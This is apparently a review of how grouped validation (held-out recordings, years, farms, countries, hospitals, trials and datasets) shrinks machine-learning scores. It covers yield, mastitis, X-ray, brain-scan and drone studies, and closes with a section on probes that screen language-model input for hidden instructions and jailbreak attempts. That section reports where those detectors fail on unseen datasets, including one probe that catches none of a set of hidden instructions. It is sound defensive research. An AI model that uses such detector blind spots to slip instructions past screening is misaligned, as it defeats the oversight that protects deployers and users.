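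Macro-F1 was 0.74 under a random split and 0.46 when Shulman left out one recording at a time. According to the theory, a random split could have scored close to 1 with eight recordings and roughly 20 features, so these recordings are probably harder to tell apart than the simulated ones. The confidence interval for the lower score, 0.44 to 0.47, is too narrow because it comes from resampling thousands of predictions as if they were independent, when there are only eight recordings. The bias that Austin and colleagues describe may partly explain why the score fell below 0.5. When an AR recording is left out, the training data contain three AR recordings and four Bebop recordings, which biases the model towards Bebop, the wrong answer.

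For the simpler task of detecting whether any drone is present, AUC fell only from 0.985 to 0.978. But DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, so segments of that recording were in both the training and test sets even in the stricter test. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the detector works in new places.

### Real differences, and fewer groups to learn from

A model can also fail on a new group without any leakage in the random split. The new group may have different inputs, or the same inputs may go with different outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates these two causes by comparing errors on the kinds of cases that occur in both populations. Suppose a lameness model does worse on farm D, where many cows are old. If it also does worse on farm D's young cows than on young cows elsewhere, the relation between gait and lameness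 is different on farm D. The rest of the drop comes from the different mix of cows.

If the score fell because the new group has a different mix of cows, data on more old cows would help, but if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, the model may need a new input, such as the type of ground. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extends this separation of causes to several changes at once. Its method calculates how performance would shift if only some of the changes had happened. It then assigns each change its Shapley value, which is the change's average contribution over all the orders in which the changes could be introduced.

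The effect of having fewer groups is easiest to see in very small studies. Saeb and colleagues used phone sensors to recognise six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. The error rate was 27% with two people, one for training and one for testing. With 30 people, it was 9% when half were used for training and about 7% when all but one were. The random-split error was about 2% throughout. More people would therefore have removed most of the gap in the two-person study, but about 5 points remained even with 29 people in training. In the ten-group example above, the limited number of training groups accounts for only 0.44 of the squared error of 5.44.

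### Telling the causes apart

The size of a drop isn't enough to identify its cause. Saeb and colleagues had attributed the drop to models recognising people, but this explanation was disputed. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents both sides. Max Little objected that the evidence was indirect. In a set of voice recordings, Little showed that the distribution of one feature in each person differed from its distribution in everyone else. Leaving out a person can then remove part of the pattern that the model needs to learn, and the model will do badly on that person even if it never recognised anyone.

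Saeb and colleagues replied that a model for diagnosing new patients has to be tested on new patients. They wrote that, with a random split and a small group of people, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of the nose. This is a good argument for reporting the score on new patients, but it doesn't establish why that score is lower.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, directly measured how well models recognise individual people. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, keeping the same label on all rows from one person, then trained and tested models with a random split. The shuffled labels contain no information about the disease, so an average AUC above 0.5 has to come from recognising people.

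For voice recordings of 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, the model reached an AUC of about 0.95 with the shuffled labels. It did no better with the real diagnoses, so it had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a test where 22 people tapped on a phone screen, the real diagnoses gave a higher score than most of the shuffled ones. Shuffled scores fell when the researchers included more people, because individuals became harder to recognise. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also saw signs of the problem Little had described, but concluded that it could not explain the drop on its own.

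Another approach is to regroup the data in steps and see where the score falls. Shulman first split drone segments at random, which gave a macro-F1 of 0.739. Keeping all segments of a file together lowered it to 0.527. Each flight had produced two files, because two receivers each recorded half of the radio band at the same time. Merging these into one recording lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.524. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from no longer having segments of the same file in both the training and test sets.

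*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tests software that separates the colours of surfaces in an image from the lighting. It compares three ways of dividing the frames into training and test sets, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality in decibels (dB). The software scored 17.65 dB when the test frames were chosen at random, 17.28 dB when it was trained on the earlier frames of each scene and tested on the later ones, and 16.16 dB when whole scenes were held out. Near-identical neighbouring frames therefore explain at most a small part of the drop. Most of it appears when the characters, materials and lighting are new as well.

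Splitting the same data in different ways can also show which kind of group lowers scores more. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), the median macro precision (precision averaged over the classes) was 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 on new devices and 0.532 on new people. The random split was also a poor guide to choosing a model. Its ranking of 112 model configurations correlated at only about 0.3 with the rankings on new devices and on new people, while those two rankings correlated at 0.89 with each other.

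The kind of group that matters can differ between datasets for the same task. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) tested a model that identifies the type of service behind encrypted internet traffic on two datasets. On 75 recordings, each of a single app, macro-F1 was 0.992 under a random split and 0.567 on new recordings. On a month of traffic from a national network, macro-F1 was about 0.78 whether the researchers split the data at random, by day or by user address, but fell to 0.588 when they held out whole servers.

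Sharma and colleagues suggest a quick check before training the actual model, which is to train a simple decision tree on a single identifier and see how well it scores. In the first dataset, a tree given only the recording number scored 0.983 under a random split and exactly 0 on new recordings. Recognising the recording would therefore be enough for a near-perfect score under a random split. Part of the 0.43 drop may have a cause other than leakage, because some apps had only one or two recordings. In one split, the only virtual-world app in the training data was Zepeto and the only one in the test data was Roblox. The model had to identify a kind of service from an app that was not in its training data, which is harder than identifying it from a new recording of a familiar app.

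Regrouping therefore shows the level at which useful information is shared, but other things may change at the same step. To separate these effects, Ifat and colleagues made one change at a time and then undid single changes. They rebuilt four published classifiers of sleep disorders and applied them all to the same patients. Switching from a random split to new patients lowered the balanced accuracies from 0.680–0.991 to 0.177–0.415, where guessing gives 0.2. Processing the signals to make different recording systems look more alike then made little difference.

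The researchers then restored only the random split. Two of the classifiers returned to about 0.99, so the split explained their drop. The other two recovered only to 0.55 and 0.60. These two returned to their earlier scores when the researchers also restored the unprocessed signals, which suggests that they had relied partly on traces of the recording equipment.

Holding out patients also doesn't remove differences between diagnoses that run through the whole dataset, such as age. In this dataset, the healthy people were 23 to 42 years old, and the patients with one of the disorders were 58 to 82. A model given only a patient's age reached a balanced accuracy of 0.504 on new patients, not far below the 0.572 of the best model that used the sleep recordings.

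## How large is the drop when years, farms or countries are held out?

In agricultural studies, the drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 1 in R². Studies that held out farms in Michigan and countries in Africa found drops of 0.2 to 0.6, whereas models of udder infection in German cows did about as well on new farms as on farms in the training data. The largest drop, for crop yields in Pakistan, came mostly from a data error. A simple average or trend line often predicted new groups nearly as well as the machine-learning models, or better.

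### Crop yields in new years

Asif and colleagues built models that predict wheat and maize yields from pesticide use, temperature and soil measurements. Their dataset had 414 rows covering 23 years. With random folds, two of the models were close to perfect. When they held out one year at a time, the same two models did worse than always predicting the average yield. The first two columns of scores show these results; all scores are R².

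| Model | 414 rows, random folds | 414 rows, years held out | 46 rows, random folds | 46 rows, years held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.994 | −0.204 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.965 | −0.063 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Support vector regression | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The table contained only 46 distinct observations, one for each crop and year. The temperature file had nine readings per year, so joining it to the yields turned every observation into nine rows with the same yield and pesticide figure but different temperatures. Random folds put copies of nearly every test row in the training data. The last two columns show the scores after the researchers merged the copies.

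For XGBoost, merging the copies shrinks the drop from 1.20 to 0.30, so duplication accounts for about three quarters of it. Roughly half of that reduction comes from the random-fold score, which falls by 0.45, as expected. The rest comes from the score on held-out years, which rises by 0.44. This is surprising because no copies had crossed the split there, and Asif and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps having nine copies of each year let the trees fit the peculiarities of single years more closely.

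The remaining drop of 0.30 is uncertain. XGBoost's root mean square error (RMSE) was 0.50 tons per hectare with random folds and 0.65 on held-out years, but the 95% interval for the held-out error runs from 0.39 to 0.87. With 23 years, the data are compatible with no drop for this model.

A much simpler method, a straight line fitted to each crop's yields over time, beat all three. Yields of both crops rose steadily over the period, and the line had an RMSE of 0.24 and an R² of 0.89 on held-out years. Every model without the year as an input had an RMSE between 0.59 and 0.74. Predicting the crop's average gave 0.78, so the weather, pesticide and soil data improved predictions only a little. A random forest that also used the year reached 0.14, but it was no better than the line at predicting later years from earlier ones.

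The result also held on a longer table, with 35 years and no copied rows, that the researchers built from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's database. On held-out years, the trend line had an RMSE of 0.29, and the models without the year as an input had RMSEs of 0.84 to 1.06.

The longer table also revealed an error that leave-one-year-out validation had missed. In the first table, using pesticide figures to correct the trend line lowered its RMSE from 0.24 to 0.16. But from 2001 to 2013 those figures fall by exactly 989.2 tons every year, which looks like interpolation, so they mainly encode the year. In the longer table, the pesticide series takes only four different values in 35 years, most of them filled in by the database, and the correction lowered RMSE by 0.02, with an interval that includes zero. Holding out years cannot reveal this kind of artefact, because it is present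 in the test years too.

The same researchers found almost no drop in a third dataset, which had wheat yields for 36 districts of Punjab over 13 seasons. XGBoost's RMSE rose from 0.240 with random folds to 0.258 with whole seasons held out, and a random forest's rose from 0.334 to 0.340. The models had the district as an input, and differences between districts made up 85% of the variance in yield, against 7% for differences between seasons. Most of the information for predicting a district's yield was therefore in its other seasons. Again, a simple rule was at least as accurate, since predicting each district's average plus a common trend gave an RMSE of 0.231 on held-out seasons.

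### Scoring a baseline under the same split

A model is worth using only if it beats a simple baseline, such as a trend line or a group average. An R² above zero is a weak standard, because a straight trend line can achieve it when yields rise every year.

The comparison is only fair if the baseline and the model use the same split. Some years and farms are easier to predict than others, so both need the same test rows. The split also determines which data the baseline can use. Under a random split, the natural baseline for a test row is the average of the same farm's training rows. When the farm is held out, only the average of the other farms is available. Comparing a model's random-split score with a baseline for new farms gives the model credit for information about the farm's usual level, which the farm's own average would also have supplied.

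A study of simulated farms shows how much the choice of test data matters. Morales and Villalobos (2023), in *Using machine learning for crop yield prediction*, used established crop simulation models to generate yields for 62 invented farms in five regions of Spain from 2001 to 2020. They trained machine-learning models to predict these yields from weather, soil and management, then tested the models on a random quarter of the rows and, separately, on the last five years. The baseline prediction was each farm's average yield in the training data. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of the average yield.

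| Prediction | Wheat, random split | Wheat, later years | Sunflower, random split | Sunflower, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 12% | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Farm's average | 42% | 42% | 53% | 42% |

For wheat, the random forest's error was more than two-thirds smaller than the baseline's under the random split, but only a sixth smaller on later years. For sunflower, the error of the farm-average baseline fell from 53% to 42% on later years, while the random forest's error nearly doubled. The increase in the random forest's error alone therefore understates how much of its advantage over the baseline disappeared.

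The later-year figures in the table come from models trained on five years of data, whereas the random split used the equivalent of 15. More data closed little of the gap. With 15 years of training, the lowest error on later years was 32% for wheat and 33% for sunflower. (Morales and Villalobos write that the choice of split changed the error by up to a factor of five, but that comparison uses an error on training rows. On test rows, it is a factor of about three.)

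Real forecasts would probably be even closer to the baseline. The simulated crops had no pests or diseases, and the models received the exact weather of the test years, which a forecaster would not have.

Some models do beat a demanding baseline. In *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?*, Fofanah (2026) predicted Sierra Leone's national rice yield for each year from 2018 to 2024, training only on earlier years. The baseline, the previous year's yield, had an RMSE of 428 kg per hectare. Every model that used past crop statistics did worse, with or without climate data. All four models that used only climate data did better, and the best, XGBoost, had an RMSE of 284 kg per hectare. Rainfall and temperature describe the season being predicted, whereas past crop statistics add little information beyond the previous year's yield.

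There were only seven test years, and the gains came largely from years in which yields changed direction. In 2019, when yields recovered from a collapse, XGBoost was off by 171 kg per hectare and the baseline by 789. But in 2018, the year of the collapse, XGBoost was off by 606 and the baseline by 364. Fofanah attributes the collapse to disorganisation after the Ebola epidemic, poor access to fertiliser and a smaller planted area, none of which a model could detect from climate data.

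An earlier version of the same project reached an R² of 0.96 with a random split. One of its inputs was the country's total cereal yield for the same year, which was nearly a copy of the outcome because rice makes up about nine tenths of Sierra Leone's cereals. The baseline comparison would not have caught this error, because a model with such an input would beat any baseline. Fofanah had to remove all same-year crop data as well as change the split.

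### New farms and herds

Farmers who rely on organic nitrogen need to estimate how much of it their soil will release to a crop, but the laboratory test is slow and expensive. A graduate project at Michigan State University tried to replace the test with infrared spectra, which record how strongly soil reflects or absorbs infrared light at each wavelength. The project's final report is *Can low-cost NIR reflectometers predict Potential Mineralizable Nitrogen in organic farms?*, from SARE, a US grant programme for sustainable agriculture.

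The researchers took 240 soil samples from 20 organic farms and scanned them with a handheld near-infrared device and a benchtop mid-infrared one. They used the scans to predict potentially mineralizable nitrogen, the amount that soil microbes convert in seven days without oxygen into a form plants can use. The model was partial least squares regression, which condenses hundreds of wavelengths into a few combined inputs. The SARE table gives R² for six versions of the spectra. The second and third use standard methods to correct for scattered light and to smooth the curves.

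| Spectra | 10 random folds | One farm held out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared, unprocessed | 0.579 | 0.218 | 0.361 |
| Near-infrared, scatter correction | 0.548 | 0.197 | 0.351 |
| Near-infrared, smoothed first derivative | 0.514 | −0.084 | 0.598 |
| Mid-infrared, full range | 0.397 | −0.207 | 0.604 |
| Mid-infrared, part of the range | 0.194 | −0.132 | 0.326 |
| Near- and mid-infrared combined | 0.130 | −0.286 | 0.416 |

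The text of the project report gives the random-fold result as 0.51, but the best model in its table scored 0.579. A shortage of samples cannot explain the drop, since each model was trained on 228 samples in leave-one-farm-out validation and only 216 in random folds. The first and third versions scored similarly in random folds, at 0.579 and 0.514, but on new farms one explained a fifth of the variance and the other did worse than predicting the average.

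Because the random folds mix all 20 farms, a model can score well just by telling the farms apart. The project summary therefore overstates the result when it describes the random-fold score as accuracy within farms. The project did not report how well the average of each farm's training samples predicts that farm's test samples in the same folds. That comparison would have shown how much the spectra add beyond identifying the farm.

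The scores on new farms may be slightly too low because the researchers chose the number of combined inputs using random folds within the training data, which tends to favour models that fit the training farms too closely. They still considered the method too unreliable for new farms and cancelled their planned training for farmers.

Performance fell much less for predictions of mastitis, an infection of the udder. Dharejo and colleagues used milking records to predict whether a cow would receive treatment for mastitis on a given day. They left out each of their four farms in turn. They also trained models on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023 and early 2024, once with each farm's own data and once with data from all four. The table shows AUC for each test farm, averaged over the study's six types of model.

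| Test farm | Trained on the same farm | Trained on all four farms | Trained on the other three farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| G | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| H | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| M | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.900 |

Average AUC across the farms is 0.910 for models trained on all four and 0.906 for models trained without the test farm. Most of the drop on farm M comes from a single decision tree, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. These differences don't measure the drop exactly, because the test rows differ. The last column covers all of 2019 to 2024, while the other two cover only the final part of that period.

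Dharejo and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly to unseen farms and recommend tuning them for each farm, but their AUCs give little support for this. Farm H was difficult for every model, including those trained on its own data, so the difficulty did not come from leaving the farm out of training. It was the only farm with a milking system from a different manufacturer, which may have supplied less informative data, but one farm is not enough to tell.

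The evidence is stronger for adjusting the alarm threshold to each farm. On farm B, logistic regression trained on all four farms detected 82% of mastitis cases and raised false alarms on 6% of the other rows. When farm B was left out of the training data, it detected 89% but raised false alarms on 12%. AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. Only 0.13% of farm B's rows were mastitis cases, so doubling the false alarm rate means much more work for the farmer.

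When herds are the groups, the choice of split can also change whether a new sensor appears useful. *Assessing different cross-validation schemes for predicting novel traits using sensor data* (Yilmaz Adkinson, Abouhawwash and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding the infrared spectrum of the milk would improve a model that predicts how much dairy cows eat, which is expensive to record. The basic model used body weight, weight change, the energy in the milk, and facts such as the cow's age at calving. The researchers had 19,942 weekly records of 1,812 cows from 46 experiments. They split the data in three ways, keeping together all the records of each cow, then of each experiment, then of each herd.

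The spectrum clearly improved predictions for new cows, where the full model had an R² of 0.89 and an RMSE of 1.59 kg of dry feed per day. It made no detectable difference on new experiments or new herds. On new herds, the basic model had an R² of 0.68 and an RMSE of 2.55 kg per day. Because these scores come from different models, the gap between them does not measure how much either model's performance drops from new cows to new herds. With only four folds of herds, the test could also have missed a small benefit from the spectrum.

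Yilmaz Adkinson and colleagues argue that the test on new herds should count most, because nearly all the herds that would use such predictions have no feed records of their own. They also call for more effort to calibrate the instruments against each other, which suggests that differences between instruments may be one reason the spectra were less useful elsewhere.

A smaller study by Lahart and colleagues, summarised in the review *Opportunities to Harness High-Throughput and Novel Sensing Phenotypes to Improve Feed Efficiency*, had more encouraging results. With milk spectra among the inputs, R² fell from 0.76 within herds to 0.64 across herds. The spectra still helped slightly across herds, where R² without them was 0.60. RMSE rose only from 1.51 to 1.59 kg, so the drop looks less serious in kilograms than in R².

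Error tends to grow as the held-out group gets broader. *Beyond Group Splits* (2026) measured this for a model that estimates an avocado's remaining shelf life from images. The RMSE was 2.42 days when the images were split at random, 3.07 days when all images of a fruit were on the same side of the split, and 4.68 days when the researchers held out all the fruit stored under one set of conditions.

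### New countries

*Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* predicted maize yields for 6,404 fields in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. It compared a standard input of satellite measurements and rainfall figures with two sets of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a large pre-trained model produces to summarise an image. One set came from Prithvi-EO, which IBM and NASA trained on satellite images, and the other from ViT-Base, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

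Across all nine combinations of input and learning method, R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 with random folds and from −0.09 to −0.03 on held-out countries. The study reports that random folds inflated R² by 0.22 to 0.38, but the differences between its scores range from 0.21 to 0.36. It also calls the random-fold scores "within-country" performance, although the folds mixed fields from all five countries.

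This matters because average yields differ widely between the countries, from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. The study scored a baseline only on held-out countries, predicting the average of the other four. But the published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate how well each country's own average would do with random folds. The table compares the RMSE of these baselines and XGBoost, in kg per hectare.

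| Prediction | R², random folds | R², countries held out | RMSE, random folds | RMSE, countries held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the country, or of the other four if it is held out | 0.27 | −0.14 | 1,563 | 1,946 |
| XGBoost, standard measurements | 0.291 | −0.068 | 1,537 | 1,886 |
| XGBoost, Prithvi-EO | 0.300 | −0.060 | 1,527 | 1,879 |
| XGBoost, ViT-Base | 0.219 | −0.040 | 1,613 | 1,862 |

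With random folds, the best model's RMSE was only about 2% lower than that of a list of five averages. On new countries, the same model's RMSE was about 3% lower than the baseline's. Its R² fell by 0.36, but the baseline's fell by 0.41. So the drop seems to reflect the loss of the country's usual yield level, and the satellite data contributed little in either test. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which learned to predict the logarithm of yield and may therefore have done a little worse in kilograms.)

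The differences between the three kinds of input are too small to interpret. On held-out countries, they were less than 0.07 in R², while the standard deviation of R² across countries was between 0.32 and 0.70. Nigeria's yields were regional statistics rather than measurements on individual fields, but the scores remained negative when the study left Nigeria out altogether.

The study also did not fully test Prithvi-EO. The model is designed for series of images over time, but the study gave it one composite image per growing season and did not train it further on African data.

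Embeddings did help in one study of a different task, identifying the crop in a field. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) used embeddings from AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarises a year of satellite and other data for every location. They held out each of five US counties in turn and identified four crops. The average macro-F1 was 0.83 with the embeddings and between 0.36 and 0.45 with three small sets of conventional features, such as how green a field is and when it is greenest. However, AlphaEarth learned partly from land-cover records, and the researchers did not check whether these overlap with the crop maps that supplied their labels.

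The ranking reversed between continents. Goyal and colleagues trained models on maize, rice and wheat fields in the United States and tested them in India, and the other way round. Models with embeddings kept 16% to 28% of the macro-F1 they had reached within a region, while two of the conventional sets kept 60% to 93%. The embeddings may have been at a disadvantage because they cover a calendar year, and so missed the first half of the growing season for the Indian fields.

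The within-region scores also need a baseline. For the American fields, a model given only the county name reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 with random folds, because almost all the rice grew in one county and almost all the wheat in another. The satellite embeddings reached 0.99, but comparing that score with guessing overstates how much the satellite data add, since the county name alone is enough to achieve much of it.

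Models scored higher when trained on a small local dataset alone than when a large foreign dataset was added. Models trained only on 50 labelled fields per crop from the target continent reached a macro-F1 of 0.64 in one direction of transfer and 0.97 in the other. Adding the data from the other continent lowered these scores to 0.50 and 0.92.

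## How large is the drop when hospitals, clinical trials or text datasets are held out?

The drop ranges from nothing to the loss of most of a model's predictive ability. Some chest X-ray models rank patients about as well at a new hospital as at the old one, although their alarm thresholds can fail badly there. Models that predict remission in schizophrenia did little better than chance in new clinical trials, and the AUC of malicious-text detectors fell by 0.08 to 0.17 on new datasets. Some of the largest drops occurred where the outcome was far more common in some groups than in others, so a model could score well on a random split just by recognising the group.

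### Clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict who would improve, using data from five international trials that compared an antipsychotic with a placebo. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Across the five trials, 1,513 patients had the necessary follow-up, with 99 in the smallest trial and 481 in the largest.

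The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs. It used 217 inputs, including symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Mean | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
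| Ten random folds within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The drop of 0.06 from random folds to new trials is more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. The score from random folds may be slightly too high, because Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings and reported the best one's score on the same folds they had used to choose it.

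The model cannot have lost accuracy because it had learned to recognise the trial, since each set of random folds came from a single trial. Remission rates ranged from 24% among the older adults to 47% among first-episode patients, so random folds of the pooled data might well have given a higher and more misleading score. The different rates may also have made the threshold for predicting remission wrong for new trials, which lowers balanced accuracy even when the model ranks patients well. The researchers found the same pattern with other definitions of improvement and with random forests.

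They offer three explanations. The patients may differ too much between trials, although the models also transferred poorly between the most similar trials. The trials may have lacked the most useful data, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on context, such as how a trial recruited its patients, which drug it tested and how it organised treatment. These conditions are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect.

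Pooling four trials did not help on average, whereas in the epilepsy study each added site improved performance at other sites. If context is the main problem, the trial result is unsurprising, because four trials provide only four contexts to learn from, however many patients they enrol.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about medical images in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana.

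Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for disease, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The pneumonia network could have used a similar shortcut, since a second network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

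Recognising the hospital does not help when all the test images come from one hospital system. The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance within either training hospital. The drop of 0.116 appears only because the first test pooled two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

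There was also a real loss, since networks trained at another hospital scored lower than local ones on the same test images. On NIH images, a network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.033 lower than one trained at NIH (0.717 against 0.750). On Mount Sinai images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the local one (0.695 against 0.802).

Zech and colleagues then drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the systems while keeping the overall rate at 5%. The table shows the AUC of a network trained on each set. The third column, calculated from the pneumonia rates, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia only from which hospital an image came from.

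| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The drop was 0.007 when the rates were equal, but when they were most unequal it was 0.258 in one direction and 0.166 in the other. This is unusually direct evidence that the networks used a shortcut, because the researchers changed how useful the shortcut was and little else. AUC in Indiana also seems to fall as the rates diverge, possibly because the networks learned less about the disease itself. This fall is less certain, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are nearly 0.2 wide.

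More recent X-ray models have kept more of their AUC. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of the same type on NIH images to recognise a range of findings. Its AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, averaged over eight findings. At two hospitals in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, averaged over ten. The network did not necessarily work better in Hanoi. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, and a wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error.

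The thresholds for flagging a finding transferred much less well. At the threshold chosen on NIH data, the network flagged 42.4% of NIH images with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) but only 0.8% of those at Stanford (one image out of 121). Its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so a hospital that relied on the AUC alone would not have known that the network was missing almost all oedema cases. For some other findings, the share of cases flagged went up instead.

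*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Thailand. Mean AUC fell from 0.994 at the institution that developed the system to 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. Sensitivity (recall) changed more. It averaged 82% across the 13 hospitals and was 67% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, although the atelectasis figure is based on only 118 cases.

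*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes models trained on one public dataset and tests them on several others. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell further and more often than AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a model's precision at every level of recall, fell by as much as 0.411. Unlike AUC, it depends on how common the disease is, so some of that fall may come from the disease being rarer in the new dataset.

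### Brain scans from new sites

Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, tried to recognise depression from the thickness and folding of the brain's surface in scans of 7,012 people from 31 sites. A neural network reached a balanced accuracy of 58% when every fold contained people from all sites, and 51% on sites left out of training. A support vector machine, a simpler method, scored 55% and 53%.

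The drop here is small because the scores were already low before sites were held out. Even the higher scores may partly reflect differences between sites. In an earlier study of the same consortium's data, a support vector machine scored up to 62% with sites mixed. This fell to 52% after the researchers applied ComBat, a statistical method that removes systematic differences between sites.

Other scan studies had much higher scores and found almost no drop. In *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning*, accuracy was 67.8% under conventional cross-validation and 66.2% with each of ten sites held out. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives*, a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, reports 74.8% with random folds and an average of 74.9% over seven held-out sites. The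 average was 76.5% for the five sites that had both patients and healthy people, but that figure leaves out some of the people in the random folds, so it does not show that the model improves on new sites.

### Detectors of malicious prompts

Companies that deploy language models often screen incoming text for malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in a document or attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. Each detector was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) as input. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 groups in turn.

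| Language model | AUC, five random folds | AUC, datasets held out | Published drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.154 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

(The scores in the last row actually differ by 0.169.) An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on the test sets that come with six of the datasets.

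Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. The published dataset sizes and class shares imply that ranking each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97. The score of 0.996 should therefore be compared with 0.97 rather than with 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, much as the pneumonia network's score should be compared with 0.861.

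The source datasets are also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right for 96.6% of prompts with a processed version of the activations, and for 89.1% with the raw activations that the main probe used. Always choosing the largest dataset would be right for about 14%.

Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop. One dataset is half malicious and half harmless, so knowing the source doesn't help classify its prompts. Accuracy still fell from 94.5% on its test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out. When that dataset was in the training data, the probe presumably learned patterns that separate its classes but not those of other datasets. On another mixed dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

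Fomin argues that single-class datasets can make the average drop look too small. Several datasets of only harmless text are so easy that accuracy is close to 100% in both tests, which pulls the average towards zero. The published drop is 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on five mixed datasets. Including a sixth dataset, which is 95% malicious, raises it to 41.1 points. The main Llama probe cannot have produced that second figure, because it still classified 63% of the sixth dataset correctly when that dataset was held out, a drop of at most 37 points. Both figures therefore probably come from another version of the detector.

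AUC can't be calculated for a held-out dataset with only one class, so the table gives AUC for the pooled outputs of 17 separately trained probes. These probes may use different scales, and the best alarm threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Some of the drop in pooled AUC may therefore come from mismatched scales, even where a probe ranked the prompts within a dataset well.

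Results varied widely across datasets. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of the prompts in one held-out set of harmful requests and 42.8% in another. It raised false alarms on about 17% of ordinary office emails, but on only 0.4% of a set of general questions and instructions. On one set of hidden instructions, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

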